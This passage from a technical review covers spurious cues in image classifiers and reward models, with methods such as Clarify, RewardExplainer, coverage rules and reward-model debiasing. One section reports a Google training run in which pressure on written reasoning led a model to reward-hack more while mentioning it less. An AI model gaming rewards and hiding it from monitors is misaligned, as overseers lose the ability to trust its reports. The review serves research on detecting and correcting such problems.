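To avoid needing named concepts, the team tried a method that automatically cuts images into segments and treats the segments as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

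### Showing people the mistakes

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) gave people an easier task. The 26 participants were native English speakers with some programming experience, and they didn't need to know anything about machine learning. Each participant worked on a Waterbirds classifier and a CelebA classifier that recognized blond hair, and spent an average of 2.7 minutes per classifier (standard deviation 2.5).

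The Clarify interface shows held-out images from one class, separated into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." CLIP, a pretrained model that measures how well a text fits an image, then sorts the images by how closely they match the phrase.

The interface also scores how well the phrase separates the images the model got wrong from those it got right. Suppose "forest" matches 80% of the images the model got wrong and 30% of those it got right. The phrase then correctly sorts 80% of the first group and 70% of the second, an average of 75%. The interface rescales this average so that guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 1, which gives "forest" 0.5. The user can try other phrases and see whether the score improves.

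Retraining needs no further human work. CLIP divides the training images of that class into those that match the phrase and those that don't, and the program refits the classifier's last layer to minimize the higher of the two average losses. This is group DRO, except that a person writes a few words instead of thousands of group labels.

The next table compares the results with those of other methods on the same pretrained network. Worst-group accuracy comes before the slash and average accuracy after it.

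| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4 / 96.0 | 31.1 / 95.4 |
| Ordinary, with balanced classes | 48.6 / 95.2 | 65.8 / 93.4 |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8 / 84.1 | 83.7 / 93.2 |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5 / 90.7 | 88.8 / 92.9 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 81.3 / 88.1 | 89.2 / 91.8 |
| Deep feature reweighting, with group labels | 78.7 / 90.8 | 90.6 / 91.9 |

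Lee and colleagues report an average gain of 17.1% in worst-group accuracy, but the gain depends heavily on the baseline. The average participant's phrase raised worst-group accuracy by 6.4 points on Waterbirds and 52.6 on CelebA compared with ordinary training, and by 21.2 and 17.9 points compared with training with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, it also lowered average accuracy by about 12 points.

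These figures are somewhat optimistic because Lee and colleagues used each participant's best phrase, chosen by worst-group accuracy after retraining. A developer who doesn't know the groups can't measure that accuracy and would have to choose by the interface's score.

Even so, this is a large improvement for less than three minutes' work. For comparison, Lee and colleagues cite a study in which people took between 4.4 and 10.2 minutes to label 100 images of handwritten characters. The best participant also did better on Waterbirds than the researchers did with their own phrases (82.5% against 75.7%).

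### Why the mistakes helped

Each Clarify screen shows images with the same correct label, separated into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. If they all show waterbirds, the presence of a waterbird can't explain the errors, so the user only has to find another difference between the two groups. A heat map of a single photograph doesn't allow this comparison. One participant described looking for "what was different about the incorrect images" and working from a first guess.

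Lee and colleagues add that people are often better at recognizing errors than at stating a complete rule. For example, someone may struggle to explain what makes a bird a waterbird but easily see that the classifier fails in forests. These explanations are plausible, but the study compared training methods, not interfaces, so it didn't measure how much displaying the errors contributed.

Clarify's users also had an advantage over Adebayo's unwarned participants, because they were told in the interface that the classifier was making consistent errors. This was a partial warning, since it didn't name the cue. Every model they saw had a real fault, so the study doesn't show how often people would see a nonexistent pattern in the errors of a sound model.

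Some participants struggled, and a few wrote phrases that were too general, such as "the model is wrong", or just described the class. Others noticed only large, obvious objects and would probably have missed a faint blur, which the heat maps also failed to show. The method also relies on CLIP to recognize whatever the user describes, which could be a problem for medical images.

There must also be mistakes to show. The Waterbirds validation set includes many waterbirds on land because its creators put them there. If every held-out waterbird were on water, a classifier that used only the background would misclassify none of them, and one side of the screen would be empty.

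For reward models, the correct answer may be in doubt. If annotators like long replies, a reward model that picks a long, inferior reply will match their label, and the pair will be counted as a success. A developer could avoid this by using questions with known answers, but that limits the search to cues that matter on such questions.

### A description of errors is not yet a cue

Clarify's users wrote phrases describing where a classifier fails. On CelebA, many people wrote "men", which identifies the group with the lowest accuracy and points fairly directly to gender as the cue. Others wrote phrases such as "darker blonde hair". Lee and colleagues count the model's errors on dirty-blond and bleached hair as newly discovered spurious correlations, but hair colour is the core feature in this task, so those photographs may just be borderline cases.

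The distinction matters for ties but matters little for Clarify, since worst-group training tries to improve accuracy on whatever group the user has described. A developer who mistook "darker blonde hair" for a spurious cue might ask for edited pairs with different shades of hair and the same label, which would teach the classifier to ignore part of what it should use. Someone still has to look at the described images and decide whether the feature should count.

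Lee and colleagues then used Clarify themselves on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found and described 31 groups of images on which a standard classifier did poorly. For instance, it recognized sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining with these descriptions raised average accuracy on the 31 groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2%. Most of the errors in these groups therefore remained even after the researchers had described the patterns.

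For comparison, the team ran Bias-to-Text, a program that captions the misclassified images and ranks keywords from the captions. Its top keyword never matched the researchers' phrase, and the phrase was among its top ten for only five of the 31 classes. For bighorn sheep, its top keyword was "goat", while the researchers had written "rocky hillside". Retraining with the top keywords slightly lowered accuracy on the groups those keywords picked out, from 45.2% to 44.3%.

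This test isn't entirely independent, because the researchers' own phrases were the standard for the keyword matches. The researchers also found automatic suggestions useful. Instead of searching all 1,000 classes by hand, they had a program choose 100 promising ones and suggest ten keywords for each as a starting point. A program can easily produce a long list of candidates, from which a person can quickly discard the irrelevant ones.

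### Explaining a reward model's scores

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, apply this idea to reward models. Their system trains a language model, the explainer, to read a prompt and two replies and describe what made the reward model score one higher. Its training involves five steps:

1. GPT-4o writes explanations for a set of scored pairs, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
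2. For each new pair, the explainer produces several candidate explanations. Each one names a single behavior that is stronger in the higher-scoring reply.
3. A language model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores the rewritten replies. An explanation passes if adding the behavior raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
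5. The explainer trains on these results with DPO. Explanations that passed are the winners, and an equal number that didn't are the losers.

The preferences in the last step come from the reward model's own scores, so no person has to judge whether an explanation sounds right. This test is stricter than looking at a heat map. A plausible but false explanation should fail it, as with the highlighted tag when the classifier ignored tags.

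He and colleagues tested the system on three reward models. For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, 35.6% of GPT-4o's explanations passed in both directions. Explanations from a Qwen3-4B explainer passed 32.3% of the time after it learned to imitate GPT-4o and 48.4% after the DPO step. Across all three reward models, the final explainers' explanations passed 38–48% of the time, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o's. More than half therefore still failed at least one of the two tests, so a developer should repeat the tests on any explanation before acting on it.

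Passing shows that a behavior affects the score, but not whether it should. A reward model may favor replies that give a worked example, which can be a good reason to prefer them, or replies that end with a cheerful offer of more help, which usually isn't. The next stage of the method collects explanations from many pairs and keeps those that appear unrelated to the quality of the reply. A person could make this choice by reading a short list of sentences, without spotting the pattern in thousands of replies.

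The system then turns each suspected bias into training pairs. It starts from an ordinary human comparison, keeps the winning reply and rewrites the losing one to include the suspected behavior. If a check confirms that the original winner is still better, the reward model trains on the new pair as a strict comparison. He and colleagues report that this reduced reward hacking (earning high scores without giving better replies) on benchmarks and largely preserved the reward model's general ability.

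Too many of these pairs can overcorrect the model, as the reversed comparisons did in the earlier two-feature example. A reward model trained on rejected responses that all offer further help might penalize the offer even when a user would welcome it. The same rewriting tool could produce tied pairs instead.

The explainer can also miss behaviors, because it can describe only those that differ between the two replies and that a language model can put into words. Its training data included two collections built around known forms of reward hacking. This should help it recognize those forms, but it is less clear how well it would find new ones.

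### Asking about what the teacher left out

A model can also go wrong because its teacher neglected a feature that matters. In the robot experiment described above, Merker and colleagues gave the robot a correct list of the features its teacher had neglected. In an earlier system, from May 2026, the robot had to work out this list itself.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from the idea that people are consistent about what they attend to. In the earlier coffee example, the cup would stay upright every time. If the teacher wasn't thinking about a nearby laptop, the arm would pass close to it in some demonstrations and far from it in others. The paper describes the chance of seeing a movement τ as

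$$P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where φ<sub>i</sub>(τ) is the total amount of feature i over the movement, θ<sub>i</sub> is how much the person cares about it, and β<sub>i</sub> is how reliably the demonstrations reflect that. If β<sub>i</sub> is zero, θ<sub>i</sub> disappears from the formula and every value of it fits the demonstrations equally well. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't mind about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it. As with the coloured digits, more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help.

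The robot therefore measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this variation with simulations in which the feature either was or wasn't a goal, because variation that is large for one feature may be normal for another. Starting from a language model's estimate of which features are likely to matter for the task, it then infers which set of neglected features best explains the whole pattern. Finally, it tells the person something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind.

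In a user study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than without guidance or after only watching the robot. The explanation works like the warning in Adebayo's study, except that the robot provides it.

However, the robot must already have a list of candidate features. The number of possible sets doubles with each feature added, so 10 features give 1,024 sets and 20 give more than a million. The number of sets is manageable for a task like carrying coffee, but not when the features include everything that might influence a chatbot's replies.

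Variation is also a poor guide to spurious cues. Suppose the laptop is in the same far corner in every demonstration. Its distance from the arm would hardly vary, and the robot could treat it as something the teacher controlled on purpose. A cue that always accompanies the right answer, like the water behind every waterbird, looks just as deliberate. Merker and colleagues mention constant features as one way demonstrations can fall short, but a search for high variation would tend to miss them.

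### When feedback reaches only the visible sign

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another place to look for cues. For example, a model may write that it plans to pass a test without solving the problem. A case from Google shows what can happen when developers use such statements in training.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) presented Google's safety work on its new model. That work included an analysis of a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on the written reasoning. Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from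 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Suppose there are 100 hacks at the start, of which about 11 are silent and 89 mentioned. If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of its frequency, there are 126 at the end, with about 46 silent and 80 mentioned. A developer who tracked only the words would think that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased by a quarter and silent hacking had roughly quadrupled.

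In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the pressure is probably why it stopped mentioning them in the other run. The increase in hacking could have come from the rest of the training instead.

The analysis examined training on written reasoning, not human preference data, so it provides no direct evidence about the effect of annotators' judgements. But people can also respond to a sign of a problem instead of the problem itself. Annotators who dislike flattery might mark down replies that begin "What a brilliant question". A model can satisfy them by dropping the phrase while still agreeing with whatever the user believes. A tie between two replies that differ only in that phrase would have the same limitation, because the comparison doesn't test agreement.

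A better edited pair for this purpose would change the opinion the user states in the prompt and require the same factual answer. But whoever writes it has to recognize that the phrase and the agreement are separate cues. The model's written reasoning might have helped with that, but it becomes less useful for finding cues once training discourages the model from mentioning them. Tests that change a prompt or a reply and measure the effect, as RewardExplainer's do, don't depend on what the model writes about itself.

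## Can correcting one cue make others worse?

Training a model to stop relying on a flattering phrase may leave its reliance on other cues in place. The clearest evidence that correcting one cue can make others worse comes from image classifiers. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that methods that reduced a classifier's errors from one cue often increased its errors from another. Programs built the images and labelled the cues, so no human comparisons were involved.

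The main test used UrbanCars, a set of images made by pasting a car and a second object onto a background scene. The classifier has to tell urban cars (such as sedans) from country cars (such as trucks), and the two spurious cues are the background and the second object. In training, 95% of urban cars are on an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars follow the same pattern with country backgrounds and objects. The two cues are chosen independently, so both match the car in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 of the 8,000 images.

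The table shows the accuracy of group DRO when it had labels for one cue or both. These accuracies are calculated from the overall scores and gaps that Li's team reported.

| Training | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
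| Group DRO, labels for both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

With background labels alone, accuracy fell by 17 points on images where only the object misleads. Labels for the object alone caused a similar drop on images with a misleading background. In both cases, accuracy still rose by more than 10 points on the hardest images, where both cues mislead.

Just Train Twice (JTT), which relies on a first network's mistakes, also tended to correct one cue at a time. After one pass through the data, the first network had mostly learned the background, so it mainly misclassified images with a misleading background. JTT then did better on those images but worse on images with a misleading object. When the first network trained for two passes, the pattern reversed.

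Li and colleagues also tested ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The team then retrained the network's last layer on images with altered textures, to reduce its reliance on texture. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points before the retraining and by 36 points after it, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. The overall drop in accuracy from the watermark barely changed, from 25.4 to 25.9 points. The evidence from UrbanCars is much stronger.

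The proposed remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of image edit, along with a classifier that weights the layers for each new image. On UrbanCars, accuracy was only 2 to 3 points below the overall score when one cue was misleading, and 5.9 points below when both were. The method needs no cue labels on individual images, but a developer must list the cues in advance and have a way to edit each one.

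### Why a group can get worse

Alavi explains the pattern with a rule for linear classifiers. Each feature has a strength, which in one version of the theory is the logarithm of its odds of agreeing with the label. A feature that agrees 88% of the time has a strength of about 2, and one that agrees 95% of the time, about 3. Edits "cover" a cue if they randomize it in every training image. A covered cue agrees with the label half the time, so its strength is zero.

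The classifier gets a group right if this total is above zero:

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{helpful, uncovered}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading, uncovered}} s_j$$

Suppose the car's shape has a strength of 3, and the background and the object each have a strength of 2. The table shows the totals before and after a developer covers the background, both for this case and for one with a weaker core feature.

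| Group | Core 3, nothing covered | Core 3, background covered | Core 1, nothing covered | Core 1, background covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cue misleads | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Only the background misleads | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Only the object misleads | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both mislead | −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

When only the object misleads, the background happens to point to the right answer and helps offset the object. Covering the background removes this help, so the total falls by 2. The classifier still gets the group right with a core strength of 3, but now gets it wrong with a core strength of 1.

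The group in which every uncovered cue misleads always has the lowest total. That total equals the core strength minus the combined strength of the uncovered cues, so covering another cue can only raise it. In this model, worst-group accuracy therefore never falls as more cues are covered, even when accuracy falls in some groups.

The rule also shows when a developer can stop covering cues. The model gets every group right once the core is stronger than all the uncovered cues combined. With a core strength of 3, covering the background is enough, because the core then outweighs the remaining object cue. Covering the strongest cues first requires the fewest kinds of edit.

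Li's team describes the pattern as increased reliance on the other cue. In the version of the theory used here, edits that cover the background don't change the weight on the object, and the object does more harm only because nothing offsets it.

Alavi's own run of JTT on UrbanCars gives some support to this account. Compared with ordinary training, JTT cut the accuracy lost to a misleading background from 8.3 to 1.2 points but increased the loss from a misleading object from 10.1 to 16.4 points. Yet swapping the object changed 13.7% of the classifier's answers, down from 18.0%, so by that measure the classifier relied on the object less. The measure is imperfect because whether a swap changes an answer also depends on how far the other features have pushed the score from zero.

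Reliance may really shift in other networks. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on photographs in which the background, a watermark or both predicted the object. On test images where these cues no longer matched the object, classifiers trained with only the background cue did worst, those trained with only the watermark did best, and those trained with both fell in between, apparently because the watermark drew some of the network's reliance away from the background. A developer who removed only the watermark might therefore get a worse classifier. The linear rule doesn't allow for this, since it treats each cue's strength as independent of the others.

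### Tests of partial coverage

Alavi tested the rule on real photographs by making exact edits to watermarked Waterbirds images. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training images, and the watermark did in 90%.

Covering only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4% but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Covering only the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8% but lowered accuracy on images where only the background was misleading from 91.9% to 86.2%. Covering both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

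These figures fit the rule closely. Once the background is covered, whether it misleads should not matter, so accuracy should be the same on images where only the watermark misleads as on images where both cues do. It was 93.5% on the first group and 93.4% on the second.

In the test with cats and dogs, the four added cues were a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained networks with every possible set of covered cues and measured how covering each additional cue changed accuracy in all 16 groups. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. When a newly covered cue had been helping and another cue still misled the network, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

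One of the rule's predictions failed. If the edits already cover every misleading cue in a group, also covering a helpful cue should do no harm, but accuracy in these groups fell by 8.5 points. The rule assumes that the core feature is clear in every image, but without the cues the network could tell cats from dogs only about 73% of the time. The added cues had been helping it classify images in which the animal was hard to recognize.

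For the same reason, on the cats and dogs, full coverage raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9% but lowered accuracy under the training conditions from 99.2% to 73.0%. On the birds, which the network recognized easily, accuracy under the training conditions fell by only 0.4 points.

The largest side effect came from a version with eight cues, four of which Alavi corrected. In 15 groups, the four corrected cues all pointed to the right answer while at least one of the other four pointed to the wrong one. Accuracy in these groups fell by an average of 42.4 points, with significant drops in 11 groups and significant rises in none. Before the correction, the four helpful cues had often been enough to offset the misleading ones.

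A developer can also weaken these effects by editing only part of the data. In simulations where half the training examples were edited, the cues that the edits targeted kept some weight, and only 35% of the predicted failures occurred. Partial editing preserves some of the cues' accidental help, but also some of the harm that the edits were supposed to remove.

### When an edit changes the right answer

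So far, every edit changed only the cue. Alavi tested faulty edits by having the program replace some birds with birds of the other kind while keeping the original labels. With only the background covered, a 5% fault rate cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, erasing the correction's entire benefit.

The same arithmetic shows why such a small share can matter. At a fault rate of 5%, the bird matches the label in 95% of the edited images, which gives it a strength of 2.94. The watermark matches in 90%, for a strength of 2.20. The bird is the stronger cue, but only 21% of the training birds are waterbirds, so the classifier also has a tendency to answer "landbird", with a strength of 1.32. For a waterbird with a misleading watermark, the total is 2.94 − 2.20 − 1.32 = −0.58, so the classifier gets it wrong.

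Alavi originally predicted a tolerable fault rate of 10% with only the background covered, but this left out the imbalance between the two kinds of bird. The corrected calculation, made after the results were known, gives 3%. With both cues covered, it gives 21%, because the bird no longer has to outweigh the watermark. Measured accuracy fell sharply near these rates. On the cats and dogs, accuracy declined more gradually as the fault rate rose, with no clear threshold.

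Inspecting a sample of edits can catch a bad editing method but may miss occasional faults. In one experiment, an automatic audit of 50 edits per type rejected the bird swap, and worst-group accuracy was 98.2%, compared with 85.6% without the audit. But even if all 50 sampled edits are sound, the true fault rate could be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level, well above the 3% tolerance. Ruling out a rate above 3% would take about 100 sound edits in a row.

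The way a model learns from an edit also matters. Alavi trained the network to give the edited image its original label and to produce similar outputs for the two versions. When the edits covered both cues and 10% were faulty, worst-group accuracy was 85.9%. It was 96.9% when Alavi dropped the requirement for similar outputs. If an edit has changed the bird, that requirement directly teaches the network to ignore the bird. Training on a tie between two replies also pushes their scores to be equal, so false ties could be harmful for the same reason, although this experiment had no preference data.

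### Finding the next cue

If correcting one cue exposes another, a developer has to keep looking. Alavi automates the search in these steps:

1. A program collects images that the classifier gets wrong or barely gets right, and others from the same class that it gets right with the highest confidence.
2. A vision-language model describes both sets. Other models turn the differences into possible cues, such as "a forest background", and discard properties of the object itself.
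3. An editor adds or removes each possible cue, and the program measures how much the classifier's score changes.
4. An audit checks a sample of the edits. The program then retrains the classifier with those that pass and starts again.

The third step measures changes in score because a cue can affect the score without changing the answer. When the images contained eight cues, changing one rarely changed the answer, since the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers found no cues in three of five runs, while the test based on scores found all eight in every run.

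Large edits can change a score for irrelevant reasons, so the test also needs placebo edits for comparison. If the edit changes a background, the placebo can substitute another background of the same type. When Alavi compared edits only with slight blurring or changes in brightness, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits. Adding the placebo comparison reduced these errors to zero, though Alavi added it after seeing the first results.

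The search worked well when the program could use exact editing tools. In one run on the birds with watermarks, the watermark was confirmed as a cue only after retraining had removed the reliance on the background, as expected if the search finds the strongest cue first.

Image-generating editors were much less reliable. In a trial on the original Waterbirds images, a checking model accepted 92.5% of the edits, but only 53% of those had the intended background. None of the three editors tested succeeded in adding or removing a watermark more than 9% of the time. A developer using these edits might think both cues were covered when the background was only partly covered and the watermark barely covered.

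In the CelebA run that kept the beard edits, retraining the last layer with the edits that passed the audit gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.0%, down from 43.5% for the same retraining without edits. Alavi suspects that the beard edits also altered parts of the face that help the network judge hair colour. The theory's guarantee about the worst group assumes that edits don't change such features.

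For text, it may be easier to train on every available kind of rewriting than to search for the ones that matter. Alavi trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on examples where the words the sentences share are misleading. The model scored 59.0% with ordinary training, 64.7% with training on all 12 available kinds of rewriting, and 62.8% when the automated search chose among them. The search had confirmed only stylistic cues.

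### What changes with preference data

Alavi's theory concerns classifiers, so applying it to preference training is an inference. This inference is fairly natural for the simplified language model described earlier, because DPO is a form of classification for that model. If the more accurate reply is also longer, length helps the model choose it. Ties that teach the model to ignore length remove that help, and the model may then choose an inaccurate reply with a more confident tone.

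But Alavi assumes that the cues are independent once the label is known, and cues in chatbot replies often go together. Long replies tend to have more paragraphs and more bold text. When cues go together, correcting one can increase the weight on another.

The balance equation from Moya and colleagues' work on ties can show this. Suppose judges reward length and don't care about bold text, but the two correlate at 0.6 across the pairs. Winners are longer by 0.06 and have 0.036 more bold text. For simplicity, suppose also that accuracy is unrelated to either. The table gives the weights after a developer replaces a quarter of the comparisons with ties whose average squared length difference is 5.

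| Training pairs | Weight on length | Weight on bold text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons only | 0.120 | 0 |
| With ties that differ only in length | 0.033 | 0.052 |
| With ties that differ in length and bold text | 0.045 | 0 |

The comparisons still favor long replies, but the ties in the second row discourage the model from using length directly. Bold text is the best substitute for length, so the model starts to reward it. A chatbot trained on the model's scores could raise its reward by adding bold text to short replies. In the last row, length and bold text vary together in the ties, as they do in the ordinary pairs, and the model gives bold text no weight.

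In the second row, combined reliance on the two cues still falls, from 0.120 to 0.076 by the measure in Moya and colleagues' theorem. A developer who tracked only that total would see an improvement and miss the new preference for bold text.

### Corrections to reward models

Experiments on reward models contain hints of such side effects. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared several ways of correcting a reward model's scores without retraining it. They used the corrected scores, not human judgments, to label pairs of replies, then trained chatbots on these labels with DPO.

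Two of the corrections address only length. One subtracts a fixed penalty per character, and the other estimates the effect of length from the scores and removes it. The table shows results for GRM, a small reward model, and for a version of Gemma 2 trained on GRM's labels. The first column covers only pairs whose replies had different numbers of exclamation marks.

| Correction to GRM | Reply with more exclamation marks preferred | Exclamation marks per chatbot reply | Characters per chatbot reply |
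|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 0.50 | 1,538 |
| Length penalty | 59.0% | 0.66 | 1,194 |
| Estimated length effect | 66.3% | 0.62 | 1,446 |
| Five cues at once | 61.9% | 0.49 | 1,511 |

With both length corrections, the resulting chatbots wrote shorter replies with more exclamation marks. This resembles the shift from length to bold text in the example, but it is weak evidence that the correction caused the increase. After the length penalty, GRM preferred the reply with more exclamation marks less often than before, so its labels don't fit that explanation. The increase is also only about one extra mark in every six to eight replies, and it didn't occur with FsfairX, the other reward model the team corrected. The result is still a reason to measure other cues after correcting length.

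Shinoda and colleagues correct for five cues: length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They look for the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with each cue, then hold those neurons (less than 2% of the total) at their median values while the model scores replies.

This avoided most side effects, but partly because it changed so little. On RewardBench pairs where the better reply was shorter, it raised FsfairX's accuracy only from 77.9% to 78.0%, while the length penalty raised it to 85.1%. On pairs where the better reply was longer, the length penalty lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5%, as expected when a helpful cue is removed.

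Correcting all five cues slightly worsened results for one of them, the number of paragraphs. When the better reply had fewer paragraphs, GRM's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.6% and FsfairX's from 75.6% to 74.9%. The researchers suggest that the corrections may interact, and leave this for future work.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) corrected for formatting more precisely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of replies with the same text, one in Markdown (headings, lists and bold text) and one plain. The team found the ten features that were most consistently stronger in the formatted versions and set them to zero while the reward model scored replies.

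They tested six reward models on RM-Bench. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hard comparisons, where style favors the worse reply, and fell by 5.1 points on the easy ones. When both replies had the same style, it fell by only 1.0 point. Alavi's rule predicts this pattern for a covered cue, which stops hurting accuracy when it favors the worse reply and stops helping by accident when it favors the better one.

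The correction was incomplete. One model, Skywork, was still 83.9% accurate on easy comparisons and 56.5% accurate on hard ones. RM-Bench's elaborate replies are also longer, so some of the remaining gap may come from length, which the method didn't target.

A cruder correction did much more damage. The team averaged the difference in internal activity between formatted and plain replies and subtracted that average from the activity for every reply. For Skywork, accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, but accuracy on easy ones fell from 88.9% to 20.8%. The correction had evidently biased the model toward plain replies. Accuracy on comparisons with matching styles also fell, from 74.9% to 54.0%, so the correction must have removed information about content too.

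In a separate test, Sun and colleagues added polite phrases to the worse replies. This lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and their method raised it to 66.0%. The result shows that the method can address a cue other than formatting, but it doesn't show whether correcting for formatting makes politeness or length more harmful. To find out, researchers could add polite phrases or padding to otherwise identical replies and measure the change in score before and after correcting for formatting. A larger change afterwards would mean that the model had become more sensitive to those cues. If the changes stayed the same but accuracy fell on pairs where those cues favor the worse reply, the likely cause would be that formatting no longer helped the model pick the better one.

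## Does feedback about one cue carry over to unlabelled ones?

No developer can list every cue a model might use. When Alavi corrected four of eight planted cues, the other four still misled the network. But those cues were separate marks on a picture. Feedback about one cue might teach a language model something more general, such as not to rely on hints, which would also make it rely less on cues nobody labelled.

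### When people edit only some core features

Around 2020, several research groups had crowdworkers edit examples, changing as little as possible to make the original label wrong. For instance, if a caption describes two children eating a pizza, the sentence "The two children are eating something" follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the sentence contradict the caption. Everything else stays the same, so the pair should teach a model that the verb matters. This is human feedback, although the workers edited sentences instead of comparing outputs.

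Joshi and He (2021) analysed such edits with a linear model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. The table shows the weights their equations give if the verb and the number word are equally informative core features and a spurious cue is as informative as the two together.

| Features that people edit | Weight on verb | Weight on number word | Weight on cue |
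|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Verb | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb and number word | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

Editing the verb flips the label but leaves the number word and the cue unchanged. Across the original and edited sentences, each number word and the cue therefore appear equally often with each label. Neither predicts the label any more, so both lose their weight.

Feedback about one cue also reduces the model's reliance on cues that nobody named, but it reduces reliance on core features that nobody edited just as much, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two. A model trained this way would fail when "two children" becomes "three children", a case that a model trained on the original data might have got right.

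The trade is worthwhile only if the edits cover enough of the core information. Joshi and He measure error as the squared distance from the ideal model's scores on a test where the cue is unrelated to the label. They state that incomplete edits do worse than no edits when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the core signal. Solving their equations under the stated assumptions gives a threshold of 50%, which means the verb-only edits in the table do as well as no edits. With either threshold, editing one minor core feature makes the model worse.

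They then tested this with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on sentence pairs from SNLI, which has the same task as MultiNLI. They sorted the workers' edits by type and trained on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half of them edited, apart from one set with no edits. The table shows accuracy on test examples of each type.

| Training data | Word substitutions | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Number words | Negation | Deletions |
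|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word substitutions | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on insertions but only 67.8% on word substitutions, compared with 75.2% on substitutions for a model trained on unedited data. In 11 of the 15 cases where the training and test types differed, training on edits did worse than training on unedited data. Three of the four exceptions came from phrase replacements, a broad category that overlaps with the others.

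Results differed on a second dataset, BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. Training with edited examples did better than training on unedited data in 10 of the 12 mismatched cases. For example, training on word substitutions raised accuracy on phrase replacements from 69.0% to 80.8%. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited, so the model could still learn from the original questions the features that the edits left unchanged. The small share of edits may explain the difference, but Joshi and He didn't vary it to test this.

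Variety helped more reliably. With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the training set included more types of edit.

### Edits against ordinary examples

Editing an example also takes time that a worker could spend writing a new one. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared training on 8,300 original and edited examples with training on 8,300 ordinary ones. RoBERTa did better on MultiNLI with the originals and edits together than with the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than with the 8,300 ordinary examples.

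One reason may be that minimal edits repeat most of the original text. The edited set had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary set of the same size.

The workers also strengthened a cue by accident. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to add "not", so negation words predicted contradiction even more strongly in the edited data than in the originals. Huang and colleagues tested models on sentences with "and false is not true" added, which doesn't change the right answer. Training on the edited data gave worse results than training on the 1,700 originals alone. On the same kind of test, Joshi and He found a score of 49.6% with edited data and 57.5% with the same amount of unedited data.

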